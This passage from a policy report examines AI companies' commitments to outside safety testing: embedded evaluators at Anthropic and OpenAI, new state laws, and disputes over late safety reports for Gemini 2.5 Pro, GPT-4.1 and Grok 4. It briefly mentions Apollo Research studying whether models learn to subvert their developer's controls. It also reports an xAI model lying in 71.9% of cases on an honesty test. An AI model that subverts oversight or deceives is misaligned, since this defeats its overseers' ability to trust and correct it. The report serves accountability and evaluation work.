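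Gyges thinks this trust is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. After the essay appeared in September, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which is some evidence of METR's independence. The objection about authority still stands. Amodei likened embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

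OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

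- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
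- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo Research has published the most detailed conditions. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the evaluators can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain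 the limits of the work as an essential part of the agreement.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but reached the same conclusion because their access was limited to agreed projects, unlike an employee's. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. These criticisms concern Altman's 2026 promise. Judged by paragraph VIII alone, OpenAI did well because it named the assessors and described what each would examine, though most of the results are still to come.

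### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Companies have a mixed record on other voluntary pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on a separate set of promises from 2023, and the average score was about 53%.

Parts of paragraph VIII now have counterparts in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report third-party involvement by the time they deploy a new model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 include the same duty, according to the Future of Life Institute. As in Seoul, a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part, but it can no longer omit the information.

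SB 315 goes further by requiring an annual outside audit of whether a large developer has met its obligations under its safety framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within thirty days of receiving it. This would make the compliance review, which two signatories promise, a legal duty with a public result. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed SB 315 among state laws in force or set to take effect, but the audits will not begin before January 2028.

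The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and he found that claim plausible.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks. They may skip this if a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also covers what evaluators need, such as enough time, computing power and access to model versions with few safeguards. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI,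 Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined, and Z.ai has taken no public position.

The detailed model reports under the code go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. Such a report may well satisfy the clause in paragraph VII about sharing information with trusted actors, but it does not satisfy the same paragraph's promise of public transparency. For instance, if Mistral's models fall under the code's safety chapter, European officials could learn in detail which outside parties tested them, while the public still would not know.

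## Did late or missing safety reports break the promise?

In 2025, critics accused several signatories of publishing safety reports for their models late or not at all. The most detailed dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because critics cited paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments.

### What Google published, and when

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, with no information about safety tests. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but none had appeared a week later. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had also not answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate.

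The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Fortune said it was six pages long, and TIME said eight. PauseAI found nothing in the card about outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. In it, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. PauseAI found no testers' names in any of the reports Google published up to then.

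On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians among its signatories, including MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while press reports counted 60. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, as Fortune had reported in April, but TIME and Fortune both dated it to February 2024 in their reports on the letter.

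Google finally addressed government testing in a statement to TIME, saying it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. It also said its outside testers included the private organisations Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME gave no dates for their work, so it is unclear whether they had access to the model before its release.

### The charges and the text

The letter contains four complaints, which fit the wording of the commitments to different degrees.

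| Charge | Relevant words | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| No safety report came with the release | Companies assess risks "before deploying" a model (paragraph I) and provide "public transparency" on how they do it (VII) | Weak: the deadline applies to the assessment, not to its publication |
| The first model card was "minimal" | "Public transparency", with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets (VII) | Partial: the text sets no minimum |
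| Google gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations | Companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved (VIII) | Good, although the text does not require names |
| Google would not confirm whether government institutes had tested the model | Governments are the first example of outsiders (VIII) | Good until Google's answer in August |

Google's defence against the first charge depends on whether it had tested the model before release. The late card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought this suggested that Google had not finished its tests before the release and perhaps still had not. But he allowed that Google might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached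 all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

Google could have cited either exception in paragraph VII to defend the short card, but it cited neither in the replies that Fortune and TIME reported.

Google's record is harder to defend under paragraph VIII. Google could argue that the paragraph refers to the process of assessing a company's "models and systems" in general, so one description might cover every release. But it would still need to have published such a description, and even the "may engage" wording in its 2026 safety framework would not have been enough. The question therefore went unanswered for this model until 28 April, when the phrase "third-party external testers" indicated that outsiders were involved but not how.

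PauseAI accuses Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII. Nolan and Kahn more cautiously called Google "potentially in violation" of paragraph VIII for not answering their questions. Paragraph VIII does not require companies to answer reporters, but PauseAI had not found the answer in Google's own reports either.

Google's delay in giving UK AISI the model is not a clear breach, because paragraph I contains no firm promise to use outside evaluations. Also, Google's home government under the commitments is the US government, even though Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. The answer TIME reported did not mention the US institute.

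### The "experimental" defence

Google rejected the accusation. In April it called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". In August it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of their development.

Google said it had not published a report because the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company uses limited, experimental releases to collect feedback and improve a model. Doshi said Google would publish a model card at the production launch, describing safety tests it had already run.

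Waiting to publish a report makes some sense, because a report on an unfinished model may soon be out of date. But Google had already opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to its hundreds of millions of free users, so the release was not limited. The commitments exempt models that are not "frontier", but they do not exempt experimental ones. They also do not define deployment. The parliamentarians' definition, that a model is deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, is more natural, because that is when the public can misuse the model or be harmed by it.

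The label also affects how to read Google's August statement. UK AISI received the model after its public release, so UK AISI's checks were part of the "development process" only if that process continued after the release.

Google also said in April that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this could leave out versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

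### When is a report due?

The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and state for each release who tested the model and exactly when. These would be sensible additions, but the last two go beyond what Google promised in Seoul.

Google's earlier promises contain no clear deadline either. In the White House commitments of July 2023, it pledged to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Unlike the Seoul text, this pledge calls for a report for each such release, but it doesn't specify when the report is due.

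Companies may need to disclose some information well before release, because the transparency promise also covers risk assessments "before and during training". Belfield therefore considers what companies should share before training begins, and with whom.

The letter also divided people who worry about AI risk. The person who started one online forum debate objected to the letter because the promise to "publicly report" capabilities had no date, and because Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing test results. They also argued that public release was a bad time to focus on, since most of the risk comes from the use of models inside companies.

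A defender of the letter replied with PauseAI's list of violations and pointed out that Google, by its own account, had not given UK AISI the model before release. The defender also thought it fairly safe to assume that no other outside evaluator had early access, which is plausible but unproven. The person who started the discussion then apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything, and agreed that Google had not, on balance, fully complied for Gemini 2.5. They added, "Maybe I just don't care much about these particular commitments."

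The concession is notable because it came from someone who had begun by defending Google's compliance. The remark about not caring is a separate judgement about whether the promises are useful. The defender answered that if nobody holds Google to its commitments, other companies will learn that they can ignore theirs. The defender also cared less about the delay itself than that it might mean Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release.

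Another argument in the debate was that most people would take a promise to report a model's capabilities to mean reporting them in time to be useful, which naturally means at release, and that Google should have said so if it intended to publish later. One participant argued that a strict same-day rule would rush the tests and distort the priorities of safety staff, and preferred a deadline of one month after release. Google's first model card would have met that deadline, but the 17-page document with the test results would have missed it by three days.

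### GPT-4.1: no report at all

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". That same week, it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and published a safety report for them. Both outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This defence fits the Seoul text better than Google's does. A model that scores below its developer's best systems on many tests plausibly falls outside the commitments' definition of frontier AI. Google could not have argued this, because it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

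The exemption still leaves the public without a safety report. As Kahn and Nolan point out, this means nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4.1's risks crossed the level at which the company would withhold a model. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than its earlier model GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below that level. The company also decides for itself which of its models count as frontier.

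OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published the tool's safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI told TIME that it had carried out "rigorous safety testing" before the launch. The parliamentarians' letter was only about Google. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said this was because Google DeepMind is based in London.

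### Grok 4: a report six weeks late

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 10 July, the blogger Willison (2025) noted that it had no model card. A week later, xAI had not responded to questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he was right that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run or whether they showed a need for more safeguards.

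xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the release. TIME's statement on 29 August that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4 was therefore out of date. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, so the Seoul text was its main public promise on the subject.

The results show why the delay mattered. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored 22%. xAI called biology the area of highest concern and described filters it had installed against biological and chemical weapons. But the card covers the versions available in August, so it does not describe the safeguards in place during the first six weeks after the July release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post that examined the card, reports that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails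 at release.

xAI at first did better than Google on outside involvement, and its original Grok 4 model card met the first part of paragraph VIII well. The card named UK AISI and summarised its findings that, without safeguards, Grok 4 posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models, and that it was less capable at hacking than a human professional.

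xAI removed it within two days. The revised card still cites "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 is weaker than professional hackers, but no longer identifies the tester. xAI did not announce the change and left the date on the card as 20 August. The blog post's author did not know why xAI had made it. UK AISI keeps some of its work private, so it may have asked for the removal, but xAI could have said so. The edit left readers with less information than they had been given two days earlier, and a reader who first opened the card in September would not have known that anything was missing.

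### Later releases

Willison recorded that Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model later in 2025. Google also named its outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day it released the model in August 2025. These examples suggest that both companies could meet the standard their critics wanted, but they do not show that every later report was on time.

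xAI also began to publish cards more regularly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is dated 19 September and describes safety tests that the company ran before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026. The dates alone do not establish whether either card came out with its model.

One of these cards showed that xAI had broken its own rules. In the week after publishing its August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. The framework allowed deployment only if a model lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard honesty test. The forum version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI reported a rate of 71.9% in the card. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. It did not directly acknowledge exceeding its limit, but outsiders could see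 this from the published figure.
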